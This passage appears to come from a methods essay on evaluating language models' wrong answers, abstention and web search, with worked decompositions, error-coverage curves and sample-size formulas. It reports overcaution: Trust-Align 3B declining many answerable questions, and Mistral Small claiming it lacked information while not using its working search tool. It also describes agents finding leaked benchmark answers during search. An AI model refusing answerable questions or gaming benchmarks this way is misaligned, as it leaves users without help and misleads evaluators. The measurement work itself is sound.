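$$150 = 300 - 150$$

This is correct but misleading. Search removed fewer errors from the newer model because there were fewer to remove. It did not get worse or cancel half of the model's improvement.

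It is more informative to look at the share of closed-book errors that remain when search is on. Let C be the number of closed-book errors and r that share, so that the number of search-enabled errors is C × r. For the older model, 600 × 0.4 = 240. For the newer one, 300 × 0.3 = 90. Search has therefore become slightly more effective. With 0 for the older model and 1 for the newer, the fall in search-enabled errors is

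$$C_0r_0 - C_1r_1 = (C_0 - C_1)\,r_0 + C_1(r_0 - r_1)$$

or, equally correctly,

$$C_0r_0 - C_1r_1 = (C_0 - C_1)\,r_1 + C_0(r_0 - r_1)$$

In each version, the first term is due to the closed-book change and the second to search.

| Invented counts | Due to the closed-book change | Due to more effective search |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book change counted first | 120 | 30 |
| Search counted first | 90 | 60 |
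| Average of the two | 105 | 45 |

Neither order is right, because the two changes happened together. An honest report gives the results for both orders, or their average and range. In this example, the closed-book change accounts for 60% to 80% of the improvement.

Wrong answers fell by 510, from 600 to 90, when a user moved from the older model without search to the newer model with search. The change of model accounts for 300 of that drop if it is counted first, but only 150 if search is counted first. OpenAI's browsing figures for o3 and gpt-5-thinking show a similar pattern. A claim such as "search explains most of the improvement" is therefore incomplete without both the comparison and the order in which the effects were counted.

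The share r is also a net figure, because search can introduce errors as well as remove them. The older model's 240 search-enabled errors could consist of 220 that search failed to correct and 20 new ones about people with similar names. Wu and colleagues found that search improved 44% of GPT-OSS-120B's descriptions that had been poor or middling without it, and worsened 32% of those that had been good. Detecting these opposite changes requires tracking each question across the settings rather than comparing totals.

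A lower r could come from a better search engine, better queries or more careful reading. If both models use the same search engine during the same week, the engine can't be the reason. Giving both models the same saved pages would also remove the effect of their queries, so any remaining difference in r would come from how they use those pages.

The invented counts also don't show why the newer model improves without search. It gives 300 fewer wrong answers but only 20 more right ones, and it mostly declines to answer where the older model guessed. It may be better at choosing which questions to answer, more cautious overall, or both.

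### Comparing a model with random refusal

A model that declined questions at random would lose right and wrong answers in the same proportion, which gives a baseline for judging how selectively a real model declines. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, GPT-5-thinking-mini attempted 48% of the questions and answered 22% of all the questions correctly. o4-mini answered 24% correctly, but its accuracy would have fallen to about 12% if it had declined at random and attempted only 48%.

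This suggests that the newer model chose well which questions to answer, but doesn't prove it, because the baseline comes from a different model. If GPT-5-thinking-mini would have got 30% of the questions right by answering them all, refusing at random would have left it with about 14%, and the gap between that and its actual score would be smaller. If it would have got 46% right, refusing at random would have left it with 22%, exactly what it scored, so it would have shown no selectivity. That is unlikely, since the newer model would have to know nearly twice as much as o4-mini, but OpenAI's table doesn't rule it out.

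A fairer baseline uses the same model twice, once with the ordinary question and once with an instruction to give its best guess. When Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, it answered 16.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly while free to decline. If it had declined at random, it would have got about 8% right, so it was more likely to decline questions it would have got wrong. This conclusion does not depend on how much o4-mini knew.

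In the full test, both models should do the guessing run. Their guesses show which declined questions they would have answered correctly, and the formulas for selectivity and caution then give d′ and c. *AgentAbstain* reports both values, each with an error range, for successive models in four families, but it measures them for actions instead of facts.

A tester should compare c only between models that answered the same questions, because, as Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, its value depends on a test's mix of examples. They also show that models with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. On a test of when to call a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it for most examples, including many that didn't need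 it.

### Curves of error against share answered

A model's ordinary behavior shows its error rate at only one level of caution. To estimate the rate at other levels, the tester ranks the model's guesses by confidence and measures the error rate among the most confident quarter, then half, then three quarters. Plotting these rates against the share of questions answered gives a curve.

Measuring the two effects separately requires a confidence value for every guess. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses the average log-probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer. If a commercial model doesn't provide these probabilities, the tester can ask the question several times and count how often the answers agree.

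In the following invented example, both models would get 40 of 100 questions right if they answered them all. The entries are wrong answers per 100 questions.

| Share answered | Declining at random | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 75% | 45 | 39 | 36 |
| 50% | 30 | 21 | 15 |
| 25% | 15 | 8 | 4 |

Refusing questions at random would give a straight line. Both models make fewer errors than that line predicts. The newer model makes fewer than the older one at the same share answered, so it is better at choosing which questions to answer. If the two curves were identical, only caution could explain why one model made fewer errors in ordinary use.

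Suppose the older model normally answers everything and the newer one answers half. Wrong answers then fall from 60 to 15. If the older model answered only half, it would give 21 wrong answers, so caution accounts for 39 points of the fall and selectivity for the other 6. If selectivity is counted first, it accounts for none of the fall, because a model that answers every question can't avoid errors by spotting which answers are likely to be wrong. The benefit of selectivity is clearer in the right answers. When both models answer half, the newer one keeps 35 of its 40 right answers and the older one keeps 29.

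The tester can also find points on the curve by stating a penalty for wrong answers. The tester asks the same questions several times, telling the model that a wrong answer loses zero, one, three or nine points. A model that takes the penalty into account should answer fewer questions as the penalty rises. If the newer model's results lie on the older one's curve, the models differ only in caution.

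The method works best if the instructions change caution and leave selectivity alone. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) offers some support for this from another field. It found that system prompts (standing instructions to a model) changed a model's general readiness to refuse more than its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. But a model may hardly react to the instructions. Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models still answered too often at penalties of three and nine, so the cautious end of the curve may have to come from confidence rankings.

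Training can also move a model along a curve without improving it. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained to decline when its sources don't support an answer. With one search, it correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary version, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. After comparing it with their other models, Thakur and colleagues concluded that the training had traded answers for caution. A test with only invented names would have shown the increase in correct refusals but not the answerable questions the model declined.

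### How many questions

Suppose the older model's true error rate is 14% and the newer one's is 10%. The number of questions needed for each condition is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one, known as 80% power. The result is about 1,030. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this type of calculation. Telling 10% from 12% would take about 3,800 questions per condition, while telling 40% from 60% would take fewer than 100.

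These numbers assume a separate set of questions for each condition. If both models answer the same questions, a paired analysis, which compares them question by question, usually needs fewer. For example, if both models fail on 6% of the questions, about 580 questions are enough to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 14% one.

Asking each question several times and averaging the scores also reduces noise. In Miller's worked example, going from one answer per question to two reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and four answers reduce it by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds in this example, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) shows that pairing and averaging together lowered the smallest detectable difference on a 164-problem coding test from about 11 points to between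 2 and 4.

Five answers to each of 200 questions give less information than one answer to each of 1,000 questions. Four questions about each of 250 people also give less information than 1,000 independent questions, because a model that answers one question about somebody correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly. If the results for the same person have a correlation of 0.3, those 1,000 questions give about as much information as 530 independent ones. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty) a third of its correct size on one reading test. Grouping matters most for the consenting group, where a tester may struggle to recruit even 250 people.

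Testing whether search has become more effective takes roughly twice as many questions per condition as comparing two error rates, because the test involves four rates. If the tester wants to draw a separate conclusion about each of the four groups, each group needs the full number of questions. With 1,000 questions per group, two models, three search settings and five repeats, the tester would have 120,000 replies to grade.

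### Faults that can spoil the result

A supposedly closed-book test may have search switched on. Jung and Gonen noticed that current consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude search the web before answering, so typing the questions into an app is not a closed-book test. Software written to detect searches can also fail. Pathirage and Srijomkwan's program counted any reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash as evidence of a search, and they couldn't correct this because they hadn't stored the raw replies. A simple safeguard is to include a few questions about yesterday's news, since a model that reliably answers them has access to the web.

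When a test allows web search, the assistant may find pages containing the test's questions and answers. Those pages are leaks, whereas pages about the person are what search should find. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such leaks on medical exams in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from one benchmark. Overall, they estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, about the size of the difference that 1,000 questions can detect. They looked for leaks by checking the logs for benchmark websites, measuring how much text each page shared with the question, and having another model judge whether the page gave away the answer. In a test about people, the questions and answers should stay private until the last run, and volunteers shouldn't post them.

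Scores from different versions of a benchmark, such as the two versions of AA-Omniscience, also can't show a change between models. Researchers have to run the older model on the new version too, with the same grader. The same model name can refer to different models over time. Pathirage and Srijomkwan requested GPT-5 mini by a name that included its release date, but requested Claude 3.5 Haiku by one ending in "latest", which a company can later reassign.

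An imperfect grader distorts the comparison most when its error rates differ between conditions. Suppose the true error rate is 10% both with and without search, and the grader catches 95% of wrong answers. Without search, it also marks 5% of the other replies as wrong, which gives a measured error rate of 14.0%. With search, it can check the links and wrongly marks only 1%, which gives 10.4%. The tester would measure a 3.6-point improvement even though the true error rate is the same.

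Removing the links before grading makes the two kinds of reply look more alike, and people should check a random sample from every condition. If they find that the grader catches a share s of wrong answers and wrongly marks a share f of the rest, then

$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{s - f}$$

which turns both 14.0% and 10.4% back into 10%. The human sample has to be fairly large, because any uncertainty in s and f carries over into the corrected rate. Thakur and colleagues had three people label 70 replies, and their grader agreed with the majority on 96% of them. The disagreements mostly concerned replies that declined to answer and then denied that the thing existed.

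It also helps to compare two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes this null test. If the older model appears to differ significantly from itself, something is wrong with the questions, the grader or the statistics. The paper also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would make such false differences common.

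Testers also disagree about how to score replies such as "I would need to search for that". Jackson and colleagues' closed-book test counts a model as declining if it says it isn't certain "without checking a reliable source", while Xie and colleagues' tests with search don't count a model as declining if it proposes to keep searching. Each rule suits its own test, but a tester who switched between them would create a difference between the closed-book and search-enabled results. Newer models may also give such replies more often, because their developers have trained them to use search tools.

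Keeping these replies in their own category avoids the problem and shows whether the model acts on what it says. The reply is a reasonable way to decline if the model has no search tool, but it is a failure to search if the model has a working one and hasn't used it. Mistral Small often failed in a similar way in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test. It didn't search for 152 of 191 questions about recent news, and on 90 of those it replied that it didn't have enough information. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39.
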